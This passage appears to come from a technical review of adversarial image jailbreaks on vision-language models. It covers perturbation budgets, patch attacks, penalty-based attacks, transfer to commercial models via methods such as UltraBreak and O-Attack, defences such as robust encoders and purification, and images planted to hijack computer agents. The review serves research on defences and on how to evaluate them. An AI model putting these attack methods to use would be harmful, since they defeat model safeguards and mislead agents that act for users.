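Bailey and colleagues also tested a constraint on the area of the change rather than its size. The attacker could set each pixel inside a square patch to any value but could not change pixels outside it. This fits an attacker who controls one picture on a web page that an assistant sees as a screenshot. The patch allows larger changes to each pixel than an L-infinity budget of 32/255 does, but only in one part of the image, so the result under either constraint doesn't set a limit on the result under the other.

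| Patch | Share of the image | Fixed sentence | Leaked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 40 pixels wide | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed, 60 | 7% | 95% | 4% |
| Fixed, 80 | 13% | 100% | 79% |
| Fixed, 100 | 20% | 100% | 92% |
| Moving, 120 | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Moving, 160 | 51% | 98% | 0% |
| Moving, 200 | 80% | 99% | 36% |

A fixed patch that covers 7% of the image is almost enough to control the whole reply. A moving patch, which has to work wherever it lands, needs about half the image to do the same. Some of the moving patches developed recognisable objects and text, although the fixed sentence didn't require them. Having to work in any position may favour large shapes, as random shifts did when Fort and Whitaker generated pictures from CLIP.

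### A penalty instead of a limit

An attacker can discourage large changes without forbidding them. Mia and Amini (2025), in *JaiLIP*, adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack to vision-language models. Starting from a photograph, they minimised

(mean squared change per pixel value) + c · (loss on the harmful sentences)

The attack used the same 66 sentences as Qi and colleagues, along with the tanh formula that keeps pixels valid. It can produce any valid image, but a large change has to lower the loss enough to offset the penalty for its size.

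The constant c sets how large a change to the image a given drop in the loss can offset. For BLIP-2, another open vision-language model, Mia and Amini used c = 0.01, so lowering the loss by 1 offsets a mean squared change of 0.01, or a typical change of about 26 steps out of 255. For Mini GPT-4 they used c = 1, so the same drop offsets moving every pixel value across its whole range, and the penalty hardly restrains the attack.

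The paper compares its method with PGD at three budgets, using Perspective API to count toxic replies. For BLIP-2 only, it also reports two measures of image distortion: structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and falls as distortion increases, and perceptual distance, which is 0 for identical images and rises.

| Attack | Toxic replies, BLIP-2 | Toxic replies, Mini GPT-4 | Structural similarity | Perceptual distance |
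|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7% | 28.0% | 1 | 0 |
| PGD, 16/255 | 62.8% | 48.5% | 0.598 | 0.478 |
| PGD, 32/255 | 64.0% | 57.1% | 0.313 | 0.660 |
| PGD, 64/255 | 61.5% | 54.2% | 0.131 | 0.851 |
| Penalty (JaiLIP) | 69.2% | 66.4% | 0.474 | 0.628 |

Mia and Amini call their images imperceptible and compare them to PGD at 16/255. By their own measures, the BLIP-2 image falls between 16/255 and 32/255, and by perceptual distance it is much closer to 32/255. The Mini GPT-4 image may be even more distorted, since the attack loss had a hundred times as much weight.

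The penalty attack produced more toxic replies than any of the bounded attacks, but it also used a different optimiser, and there was no unbounded PGD run for comparison. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from removing the hard limit.

The PGD experiment nearly repeats the one by Qi and colleagues on Mini GPT-4, with the same sentences and number of steps. Toxic replies rose up to a budget of 64/255 in the original but peaked at 32/255 in the repeat. The budget at which they peak seems to depend on the run as well as the model, so a tester needs several images per budget before drawing conclusions from a small rise or fall.

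The method also works outside the usual toxicity tests. Mia and Amini optimised images on 130 harmful replies about transport, then asked 150 questions on the subject. GPT-5 judged 84.67% of Mini GPT-4's replies harmful, up from 46.67% with a clean image.

### Encoders trained on small changes

Most defences for these models assume a small budget. LLaVA, for example, uses CLIP's image encoder, so a developer can make the encoder more robust and put it back without retraining the rest of the model. TeCoA fine-tunes the encoder on attacked ImageNet pictures with their class names. FARE needs no labels, because it trains the encoder to give an attacked picture nearly the same output as the original encoder gives the clean one. Sim-CLIP increases the similarity between the encoder's outputs for the clean and attacked versions of a picture.

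The versions tested here all trained on changes of at most 4/255. *Robust CLIP* (2024), which introduced FARE, notes that jailbreak attacks allow "a large perturbation-radius", unlike its own setting. Qi and colleagues object more generally that adversarial training and certified guarantees assume a small change, while a jailbreaker has no need to hide the change. They add that such defences need too much computation for models of this size and usually assume a fixed set of classes. Fine-tuning only the encoder, and comparing its outputs instead of class labels, avoids much of the computation and fixed-class problems but still assumes a small change.

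Protection begins to fade soon after the attack exceeds the budget used in training. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) attacked captioning models whose image encoders were trained at 4/255, and scored the captions by their similarity to ones people had written. LLaVA with FARE scored 117 on clean pictures, 35 at 4/255 and 18 at 8/255. The researchers' own approach trains LLaVA around much larger encoders, adversarially trained on web-scale data. The best of these models scored 110 on clean pictures, 77 at 4/255 and 47 at 8/255.

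They also tried to make the model output three chosen strings, using 25 pictures. The attack succeeded every time with ordinary CLIP, even at 2/255. It succeeded 12% of the time with FARE at 8/255, and never with their best encoder. Bailey and colleagues had 0% success with their fixed sentence at 2/255, but their image had to work with any instruction, while this attack optimised a separate image for each picture and string. An image that has to work in many conversations probably needs a larger budget than one built for a single case.

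Two groups have used Qi and colleagues' attack to test these encoders with budgets far larger than the training budget. A budget of 128/255 leaves the attack almost unbounded, although a white pixel still can't become darker than mid-grey.

Malik and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B with about 1,200 prompts. In *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*, Hossain and Imteaj (2024) attacked the LLaVA model built on Llama-2-13B with 100 prompts and used a different judge. Their defence, Sim-CLIP+, extends Sim-CLIP. The table gives the share of toxic replies.

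| Encoder, all robust ones trained at 4/255 | Malik and colleagues, 128/255 | Hossain and Imteaj, 16/255 | Hossain and Imteaj, 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 42% | 48% | 61% |
| FARE | 25% | 42% | 33% |
| Sim-CLIP or Sim-CLIP+ | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| Large encoder, 632 million parameters | 23% | – | – |
| Large encoder, 1 billion parameters | 11% | – | – |

At 32 times the training budget, the largest encoder still cut toxic replies by almost three quarters. Qi and colleagues are right that training at 4/255 gives no assurance beyond that budget, but some protection seems to carry over. Many of these prompts get toxic replies even with an ordinary picture, so some of the remaining toxicity may not come from the attack. Neither comparison includes the rate of toxic replies with ordinary pictures.

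Here, the size of the budget matters less than whether the attack adapted to the defence. Malik and colleagues describe their attack as white-box, which implies they optimised images against each defended model. Hossain and Imteaj made their images on one LLaVA model, apparently with the ordinary encoder, and reused them against the defended versions. An attacker who knew about Sim-CLIP+ would instead compute gradients through it.

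This may explain why the two groups rank the defences differently. Sim-CLIP+ did better than FARE against the reused images, while Sim-CLIP did worse than FARE in the white-box test. The models, prompts and judges also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

There are other reasons to doubt the results for Sim-CLIP+. Its toxicity is the same at 16/255 and 128/255, which could mean that the defence works equally well at both, or that the images don't affect toxicity at all. Hossain and Imteaj also write that their training works by "effectively obfuscating gradients", and in 2018 Athalye and colleagues broke defences that relied on obfuscated gradients. The figures in the Sim-CLIP+ table are also best read as rough. For the undefended model at 16/255, 48% of replies are toxic but only 43% show any of the listed kinds of toxicity, which is impossible if general toxicity is one of them.

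Robust encoders help less when the harmful content is readable. The HADES attack writes part of the request into the image and adds a harmful picture. In the test by Malik and colleagues, it succeeded 62% of the time with ordinary CLIP, 56% with FARE and 45% with the better of the two large encoders. An encoder that preserves a picture's meaning also preserves the words written in it, so adversarial training can't be expected to remove them.

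A robust encoder also protects a model little if the model uses an ordinary encoder too. Some models combine several encoders to capture more detail. When Malik and colleagues added ordinary CLIP to their largest robust encoder, the caption score at 4/255 under a somewhat weaker attack than the one above fell from 93 to 18, because the attacker could exploit CLIP.

The training also makes models more vulnerable to some image changes outside the budget. As artificial fog increased from its lightest to its heaviest level, the caption score fell by 14% with ordinary CLIP, 84% with FARE and 57% with the largest robust encoder. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) likewise finds that robust CLIP does worse than ordinary CLIP in most tests with natural image variations.

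### Purifying the image first

A developer can also clean each image before the model sees it, which doesn't require a budget in advance. One method, DiffPure, adds noise to the image and then rebuilds it with an image generator. Qi and colleagues tested it on all four of their adversarial images at three noise levels. At a level of 0.25, the input to the generator keeps about 97% of the image's original strength, and at 0.75 it keeps about 66%. The table shows the share of replies with any toxicity, as scored by Perspective API. The rate with an ordinary, unpurified picture was 34.8%.

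| Attack | Not purified | Noise 0.25 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6% | 49.8% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| 32/255 | 59.4% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| 64/255 | 67.2% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| No budget | 66.0% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 31.0% |

All three noise levels work against the unbounded image, reducing toxicity to the ordinary rate or slightly below. Against the image at 16/255, the lowest level removes only about a fifth of the toxicity that the attack added, and the highest removes less than a third. Qi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that all three levels work.

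Hossain and Imteaj also found that the smallest attack survives best. After DiffPure at a noise level of 0.25, the toxicity of the Llama-2 model was 38% for the attack at 16/255 and 27% for the one at 128/255. One possible reason is that the generator preserves more of an image when its subject is still recognisable than when noise obscures it. A lightly altered panda still looks like a panda, so the rebuilt image may stay close to the altered one and retain some of the adversarial pattern. Neither group tested this explanation.

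Simpler cleaning methods can have the opposite effect. Bailey and colleagues added random noise to their fixed-sentence images or compressed them as JPEG files. Images made with larger L-infinity budgets were more robust to the noise, and moving patches still worked at high levels of both noise and compression. The attack that works best on an undefended model may not work best on a defended one, so testers should rerun each budget with the defence in place.

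None of these attacks was adapted to the purification step, which could be done, for instance, by averaging gradients over many draws of DiffPure's noise. Purification also protects a model only when the developer runs it, because anyone with their own copy of the model can skip this step.

### What newer models show

The budget sweeps on Mini GPT-4, BLIP-2 and LLaVA tested open models from 2023, which had much less safety training than current ones. The results were relevant to commercial models at the time. According to Qi and colleagues, OpenAI cited their work in its safety report on GPT-4V, confirmed similar threats in its own tests and added protections. This doesn't show what budget an attacker would have needed against GPT-4V, or whether its successors would require a larger one.

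Recent work on defences has mostly kept to small changes to the picture. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes the usual budget for attacks on CLIP as very small, for example 1/255. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves on FARE by also training on full captions, so that an attacked picture stays close to its own description and far from others. Its main tests use 2/255 and cover classification, captions and questions about pictures. The vision-language model it defends is still LLaVA-1.5, from 2023.

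The evidence on newer commercial models comes from a different kind of attack. Azulay and colleagues tried a symbol code on Claude Haiku 4.5 and showed that images can still weaken refusals in a newer model, but their attack involved no pixel budget. None of these studies measured how the success of optimised pixels would change in such a model between a budget of 8/255 and no budget.

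## Bounded and unbounded images against models the tester cannot open

Testers don't have the weights of most commercial vision-language models, so they usually optimise the image on a substitute, an open model that does a similar job, and hope that the image also works on the target. A looser bound, or none, can only help an attacker who optimises on the target itself, as long as the search is good enough, but an attacker who optimises on a substitute may use the extra freedom to exploit quirks that the target doesn't share.

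### Why more freedom can hurt transfer

Suppose the attacker wants to raise the score that a model gives to a harmful reply. Moving the image one unit in the shared direction raises the score by 1 on both the substitute and the target. Moving it one unit in the private direction, which is at right angles to the shared one, raises the substitute's score by 10 and leaves the target's unchanged. The substitute's gradient therefore points mostly in the private direction. A step of length 1 along that gradient raises the substitute's score by √(1² + 10²), or about 10, and the target's score by 1/√101, or about 0.1.

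Now suppose a restriction on the image cuts the private slope from 10 to 1. The same step then raises the substitute's score by 1.4 and the target's by 0.7. The attack is now seven times stronger on the target, which is the model the attacker cares about, even though it is seven times weaker on the substitute, which he can measure.

A distance budget doesn't have this effect in the linear example, because halving the distance halves both gains and leaves their ratio the same. Closing off private directions helps, but an L-infinity budget closes off none, since every pixel value can still move up or down. Real networks aren't linear, so a budget might still help if large changes depend more on quirks than small changes do.

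Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) varied the budget in a test on image classifiers in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They trained ten CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random seed, and optimised each adversarial change on one to seven of them. A larger budget made the attack stronger on the networks it was optimised on but didn't improve transfer to the others. The budgets ran from 0.25 to 1.0, and even the smallest is about eight times 8/255 if pixels run from 0 to 1. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether attacks with small budgets transfer better than attacks with large ones.

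### More than 40 open models

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested transfer among more than 40 open models. Most came from Prismatic, a suite that combines several image encoders and language models, so the researchers could check which parts two models had to share for an image to transfer. They optimised each image to make useful answers to a set of harmful requests more likely. Claude 3 Opus then rated the replies to new requests from 1 to 5 for how harmful and helpful they were. The researchers rescaled these ratings to run from 0 to 100%, so the reported percentages are average ratings, not the share of attempts that succeeded.

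The attack succeeded on every model it targeted, usually within 500 steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. But an image optimised on one model didn't work on any other, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model. An image optimised on eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on every other model. Optimising it took about as many steps as attacking a single model and reached the same loss.

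Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for easier cases, using models that were nearly copies of the attacked one.

| Target | Rating without the attack | Rating under the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked model itself | – | About 87.5% |
| Same starting weights, extra training data | About 15% | 40% to 60% |
| The attacked model after three passes through its training data instead of one | About 30% | About 40% |
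| Same starting weights, but with the connector trained alone first | – | No transfer |

When the researchers attacked eight near-copies together, the rating on a ninth came close to the maximum. The exception was the model whose connector, the layer between the image encoder and the language model, was first trained alone. Few attackers have eight near-copies of a commercial model. A company that lightly fine-tunes a public model and keeps the result private may be more exposed, since an attacker could make near-copies from the same public model.

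The appendix gives no pixel budget. The researchers optimised images of 512 by 512 pixels for 50,000 steps, starting from random noise or a photograph, and the choice of starting image made no difference. The appendix lists an "epsilon" of 0.0001, but this is a setting of the optimiser, Adam, and doesn't limit how far the image can change. At these settings Adam moves each value by roughly 0.001 per step, so a pixel value could hardly have moved by more than half its range in 500 steps. Pixel values could move further over the remaining steps, but Schaeffer and colleagues found no transfer there either. They ran no bounded version for comparison.

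Schaeffer and colleagues' result contradicts *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, which reported transfer between open models. They give reasons to doubt that report. The paper counted any reply that didn't open with a known refusal phrase as a success, even if it was nonsense, and gave no success rates without the attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA one of the paper's example requests with no image, it wrote almost the same harmful reply as in the paper. The paper's success rate on LLaVA, about 25%, also roughly matches what they saw in their own models with no attack.

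### Too many images, or too many private codes

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the image may have "too many degrees of freedom". A text attack that picks 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10^104 options, while there are about 10^1,900,000 possible images of 512 by 512 pixels. So there may be many images that jailbreak any eight given models and have no effect on a ninth. This would also explain why attacking eight models took no longer than attacking one.

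They offer this as a conjecture and ran no experiment that varied how freely the attack could change the image. A budget of 8/255 would test it only weakly, because it would still allow about 10^968,000 images. The size of the space also can't be the whole explanation, since adversarial images for classifiers come from enormous spaces too and often transfer to other models.

Gupta and colleagues attribute the failure to each vision-language model's encoder and connector learning their own numerical code for pictures. They illustrate this with two networks that compute the same function but store their internal values in different coordinates, one a random rotation of the other. Any change to the input affects both networks equally. But the change to the internal values that most damages one network typically has only √(2/(πH)) of that effect on the other, where H is the number of internal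 values. For H = 4,096, this is about 1.2%. The change is also as likely to help the other network as to harm it.

On this view, text is the real input to a vision-language model, and a picture acts more like a change to the language model's internal values. Gupta and colleagues support this with three experiments on Prismatic models:

- Text attacks optimised on two models transferred to others with success rates between 0% and 100%, depending on the target.
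- No two of the models they compared had similar codes for the same pictures just after the connector.
- When they skipped the encoder and connector and optimised the language model's image input directly, the attack did transfer.

The connector result from Schaeffer and colleagues fits this explanation well, because training the connector differently was enough to stop transfer between otherwise similar models. The two explanations are also compatible, because private codes create directions that only the substitute responds to, and an unbounded image lets the attacker use all of them.

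### UltraBreak's restrictions

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, restricted the image and got much better transfer. Their attack, UltraBreak, has no distance budget. It starts from random values and optimises one image for many requests on a single substitute, Qwen2-VL-7B. The restrictions apply to the kind of pattern the image can contain:

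- The attack shifts, rotates and resizes the image at random on every step, so the pattern can't depend on exact pixel positions.
- A fixed rescaling discourages extreme pixel values.
- A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels favours smooth shapes over static.

UltraBreak also rewards replies that are close in meaning to a harmful answer, whereas earlier attacks rewarded one exact wording. Each request includes a fixed instruction about how to begin the reply, so the attack relies partly on text. Cui and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and measured the attack success rate on two collections of harmful requests, SafeBench and AdvBench. The columns for other models give the average success rate across four models that the attack never used.

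| Version | SafeBench, substitute | SafeBench, other models | AdvBench, substitute | AdvBench, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction, no image | 15.9% | 40.8% | 10.2% | 25.5% |
| Image without the restrictions | 89.8% | 52.0% | 63.3% | 29.9% |
| Restricted image, exact wording rewarded | 72.4% | 55.8% | 57.7% | 40.2% |
| Full attack | 81.6% | 71.8% | 72.7% | 57.6% |

On SafeBench, dropping the restrictions raised success on the substitute model by 8 percentage points and lowered it on the other models by 20, as overfitting would. On AdvBench, the unrestricted image did worse on the substitute too, so the restrictions seem to do more there than prevent overfitting. Cui and colleagues write that the unrestricted image fails to transfer, which is a little too strong, because on SafeBench it still beat the version with no image by 11 points.

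The average also hides large differences between models. LLaVA complied with 92.1% of the SafeBench requests with only the fixed instruction and 88.3% under the full attack, so the image added nothing. GLM-4.1V went from 7.6% to 66.0%, but it complied with 46.0% of the same requests when the researchers asked them plainly. The fixed instruction alone had therefore lowered GLM-4.1V's compliance, and most of the increase with the image only made up for that drop.

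UMK, an older attack in the same comparison, optimises an image and a piece of text together. It succeeded on 97.8% of SafeBench requests on the substitute model but only 20.0% on five other models, which complied with 40.6% of requests without an attack. An attack can fit its substitute so closely that it works less well on other models than simply making the request.

The strength of the smoothness penalty matters as well. Cui and colleagues tried four settings on SafeBench, with the other restrictions in place.

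| Weight of the penalty | Qwen-VL | GLM-4.1V | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.3% | 70.5% | 65.9% |
| 0.2 | 77.8% | 67.0% | 72.4% |
| 0.5 | 72.7% | 66.0% | 69.4% |
| 1 | 65.4% | 61.0% | 63.2% |

The average peaks at a penalty weight of 0.2, but the whole gain comes from Qwen-VL, and GLM-4.1V does best with no penalty. The best weight could be different for another target, and an attacker who can't open the target has no good way to choose it in advance.

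These experiments come closest to testing the conjecture about degrees of freedom, and they partly support it. However, they use one optimised image per version, and the main comparison removes all the restrictions at once. They also don't show that a small distance budget would help, because none of the restrictions keeps the image near a starting picture, and a smooth pattern can be as far from a photograph as static is.

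The appearance of the restricted images may be a better clue to why they transfer. They developed shapes resembling letters, and Cui and colleagues suggest that these shapes transfer because many vision-language models learn to read text in pictures. If so, the restrictions work more by pushing the attack towards patterns that most models recognize than by reducing the number of possible images. The private codes that Gupta and colleagues describe would then be less of an obstacle, since each model converts a letter into its own code.

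### Results on commercial models

Cui and colleagues also tried UltraBreak on five commercial models, again with Qwen2-VL-7B as the substitute. They left the most harmful requests out of the test on the three small models.

| Model | No attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26.0% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5 | 24.0% | 26.0% |
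| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0% | 20.0% |

The percentages are consistent with about 50 requests per model. At that size, the gain on any one of the three small models could be chance, but their combined rate rose from 20% to 32%, which is less likely to be chance. The gain on GPT-5 would be a single request. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack and the two older attacks in the comparison all did worse than asking plainly. The image may have made the model more likely to refuse, or made the request harder to follow.

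Cui and colleagues blame the difference in size between the substitute and these two models. Among open models, transfer generally improved with a larger substitute and got worse with a larger target. Size is a plausible explanation, but large commercial models also differ from small open ones in safety training, and the experiment can't separate the two possible causes. An attacker with GPT-5's weights might still find an image that works.

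### Changing what the model sees

Even within a budget, attacks transfer much better when they change only what a model recognises in a picture. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) alter a picture within an L-infinity budget until three open CLIP models represent it much as they represent a chosen target picture. They then ask commercial models about the altered picture, having sent those models nothing during the optimisation. In one example, the target was a photograph of a market, and six commercial models described the market scene when given the same altered picture.

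The table compares their method, O-Attack, with M-Attack, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. Both attacks used the same three CLIP models as substitutes.

| Target | M-Attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2% | 80.9% |
| Average of ten commercial models | 36.2% | 77.1% |

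The full title of Li and colleagues' paper claims a success rate above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. The lower figures here could come from newer targets, different substitutes or different scoring, so they don't show that commercial models have become more robust.

O-Attack gets its advantage by preventing overfitting to the substitute models. It compares the pictures at several late layers of each CLIP model instead of only the last, and randomly switches off parts of the models during the search. It also maximises the average match across substitutes and altered views of the picture, while penalising differences in the match. This penalty discourages changes that only one substitute responds to, because they make the match differ between substitutes. O-Attack also keeps the change within an L-infinity bound, which again shows that limiting distance and preventing overfitting are separate.

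One reason a false market scene transfers when a jailbreak doesn't is that the attacker knows a solution exists. The market photograph makes every competent model describe a market, so all of them must recognise some of the same features, and the attack only has to reproduce enough of those features within the budget. No image is known to jailbreak every model.

Developers also train the language model to describe whatever picture it receives, so once the encoder represents the picture as a market, the rest of the model helps the attacker by describing one. A jailbreak works against the language model's training, so the attacker has to control how the picture affects the model's refusals. That effect depends on the connector and on training that differs from model to model.

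The success of these attacks also limits the claim by Gupta and colleagues that image attacks behave like changes to internal values. Attacks can transfer between models when they work through what the picture appears to show. The claim fits attacks that depend on the exact numbers reaching the language model, as most optimised jailbreaks probably do.

Misleading a model about a picture can still be a safety problem. Nie and colleagues did this to get unsafe images past content moderation. They also found that letting the models reason for longer gave no reliable protection and could make the attack more effective. If a model starts from a false description of the image, it will still reach false conclusions even when it reasons carefully.

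### Attacks that query the target

An attacker who can query the target many times doesn't need a substitute model. Nie and colleagues divide query-based attacks into those that use the scores a model returns and those that see only its final answer. Attackers with access to scores often use them to estimate a slope. They add a faint random pattern to one copy of the image, subtract it from another, and compare the two scores to see whether moving along that pattern helps the attack.

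Two queries give the slope along only one random direction. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a random direction typically captures about 1/388 of the gradient's length, so the attacker needs many queries. If he varies only a coarse grid of 14 by 14 coloured squares, the image has 588 free values and a random direction among them captures about 1/24. Restricting the image helps here too, but it does so by reducing the number of queries rather than by preventing overfitting to a substitute model, since this attack doesn't use one.

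This search is harder for jailbreaks because many services return only text. If the model refuses both copies of the image, a judge may rate both replies as harmless, and the attacker learns nothing about which way to change the image. The company can also notice thousands of nearly identical images arriving with the same forbidden request. A tester who reports a failed query-based attack should therefore give the number of queries and say what the model returned, because both limit the attack even without a pixel budget.

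## When an attack on a generative model still needs a budget

A jailbreak test doesn't need a budget because a harmful reply counts as a failure whatever the starting image showed. In many other tests of generated text, the starting image matters. A description, for example, is right or wrong only in relation to the picture it describes. In other cases, the attacker has to get the altered image past a person who will look at it. Both situations limit how the attacker can change the image, but in different ways.

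### Captions and answers about a picture

Suppose people have written a set of captions Y(x) for the starting image x, and a score S measures how well the caption from the model g matches them. The attacker looks for an image x′ that makes this score as low as possible:

S(g(x′, p), Y(x))

The formula includes the starting image, as it does in a classifier test, so swapping in a different image counts as a successful attack even if the model describes the new image correctly. The same happens with questions, because removing the horses from an image changes the correct answer to "How many horses are there?"

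*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) counts a reply as correct if it identifies the object in the original photograph, and limits the attack to 16/255.

A tester could drop the budget by asking people to write a new caption for every attacked image, just as the bird-and-bicycle contest had people label its images. This would take far more work than a contest with two labels, because one picture has many acceptable captions.

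Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, considered an honest user who gives a model a picture from someone else's website and trusts the reply. They attacked OpenFlamingo, an open vision-language model, with budgets of 1/255 and 4/255, because people can hardly see changes that small. For each picture, the attack took 500 gradient steps to make one correct caption or answer less likely.

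They scored captions with CIDEr, which counts the word sequences a caption shares with human captions and gives more weight to rare sequences. The worst possible score is 0, and good captions can score above 100.

| Test | No attack | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 84.0 | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 59.6 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| OK-VQA questions (accuracy) | 34.7% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
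| VizWiz questions (accuracy) | 17.9% | 3.1% | 2.1% |

For comparison, Schlarmann and Hein shuffled the human COCO captions so that each picture got a random one. These scored 3.0 on average, higher than the model's captions under attack at 4/255. In their examples, the model attacked at 1/255 wrote fluent captions of the wrong scene, such as a giraffe drinking from a bucket for a picture of horses. At 4/255 it sometimes kept repeating a phrase, which may explain the lower score, because such repetition has less in common with a human caption than an ordinary sentence about something else does. A user would probably notice the repetition, so the 4/255 attack may be less deceptive even though it lowers the score more.

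### Making a caption carry a message

Schlarmann and Hein also tried to make the model write a sentence of their choice. An attempt succeeded only if the reply contained the whole sentence.

| Sentence | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| "Please reset your password" | 51.7% | 100% |
| A longer false health claim | 4.0% | 83.8% |

Making the model write a chosen sentence is harder than spoiling a caption. In a smaller test at 1/255, ten steps lowered the caption score to 38.6, but the model never wrote the chosen sentence. It did so for 12% of the pictures after 100 steps and for 83% after 5,000.

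The attack counts as successful if the model outputs the password message, whatever the starting image shows. Without a budget, an attacker could write the message across the photograph in large letters, and the model might read it out. The attack needs a budget because the honest user also sees the photograph and could notice the change. Schlarmann and Hein raise this objection to another attack on honest users, which set no limit on the changes. They expect users would notice them.

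However, the user has never seen the original. A dishonest website can choose any photograph and add visible grain, as long as the result looks like an ordinary picture. In the scheme by Gilmer and colleagues, this attacker needs a non-suspicious input, which can differ from the original by much more than 4/255. As with classifiers, the stricter limit matters mainly when a defended model passes the test, because the model might still fail on a grainier picture that nobody would question.

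Schlarmann and Hein mention models that describe surroundings to people with impaired vision, some of whom can't check the picture at all. An attacker who targets such a user has less need to hide the change. But a test that counts false captions still needs either a budget or new reference captions for the changed pictures, because otherwise it would count a correct description of a swapped picture as an error.

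### A test of captions and questions from 2026

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) ran the same kind of test on LLaVA with 500 pictures from each of six collections. They attacked each picture in two ways, both with a budget of 8/255. The simpler attack made one human caption or answer less likely. The stronger attack used several captions or answers for each picture, then tried again with more precise arithmetic on the pictures where it had not yet succeeded.

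| Image encoder | Captions, no attack | Simple attack | Strong attack | Questions, no attack | Simple attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| Large-scale adversarial training | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| The same, with adversarial training of LLaVA too | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

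FARE loses two thirds of its remaining caption score when the attack changes but the budget stays the same. This is probably partly because a picture has several correct captions. If an attack steers the model away from one of them, the model may still write another, which also raises the score. A classifier test doesn't have this problem, because each picture has a single correct label.

Defences can still perform very differently under a small budget. In tests by Wang and colleagues, LLaVA with ordinary CLIP answered 2.5% of questions correctly at a budget of 2/255, while their dual fine-tuning raised this to 30.1%.

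The 2026 test also included attacks meant to force chosen captions at a budget of 8/255. They succeeded almost every time against ordinary CLIP and in most cases against FARE. In an earlier test of the same design, the attack succeeded against FARE only 12% of the time. For the 2026 test, Malik and colleagues retrained FARE on 336 by 336 pixel images instead of 224 by 224. The larger images give the attacker more than twice as many pixel values to change, which may explain part of the difference.

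Limiting the area an attack changes can serve the same purpose as limiting the strength of the change. *CaptionFool* (2026) changes only 7 of the 577 patches (1.2%) into which a captioning model divides its input. The same change, applied to any picture, makes the model write a chosen caption 94% to 96% of the time. Changing so small an area can hardly replace a photograph's subject, so most of the human captions should still fit. People could well see the altered patches, though, whereas they would not see a change limited to a strength of 1/255.

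### Images planted for an agent to read

An agent is a model that acts for its user, for example by clicking and typing on a computer. Many agents work from screenshots, so anyone who can put a picture on the screen can try to influence them. Bailey and colleagues imagined such an attack on an assistant that sends emails. The attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wants, whatever the picture originally showed. Scoring it therefore requires no budget, and any limit on changes to the picture has to come from the attacker's situation.

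Three studies gave the attacker very different amounts of freedom. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024), the attacker is a seller on a shopping site who can make small changes to one product photograph. In *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025), the attacker hides changes in a desktop background or a social media post. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024), the attacker puts visible pop-ups on the screen.

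| | Wu and colleagues | Aichberger and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | One picture, under 5% of the page | A patch of about one-seventh of the screenshot | Free space on the screen |
| Change to pixel values | At most 16/256 | Small L-infinity budget | No limit |
| Access to the agent's model | Often none, but gradients from other models | White-box | None |
| What counts as success | The agent achieves the attacker's goal | The reply matches a chosen program exactly | The agent clicks on the pop-up |
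| Success rate | Up to 67% of tasks | 75% to 100% on new requests and screens | 62% to 100% of steps |

The attacks can't be ranked by their rates, because each study counts a different outcome as a success. A step in which the model clicks on a pop-up is a much easier target than an exact 52-token program.

### The seller's photograph

Wu and colleagues wrote 200 tasks in which an attacker tries to mislead a shopping or browsing agent. In some, the attacker wants the agent to believe something false about a product, such as its colour, and in others to add the attacker's product to the basket or leave a comment. Each task begins on the page with the altered picture, so the success rates don't account for the chance that an agent would never have opened that page.

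Many of these agents use a small open model to caption the pictures before a larger commercial model selects an action. Wu and colleagues attacked the small model with PGD, and 92% of its captions then contained the attacker's text. The agent built on GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 31% of tasks, compared with 67% for the one built on the older GPT-4V.

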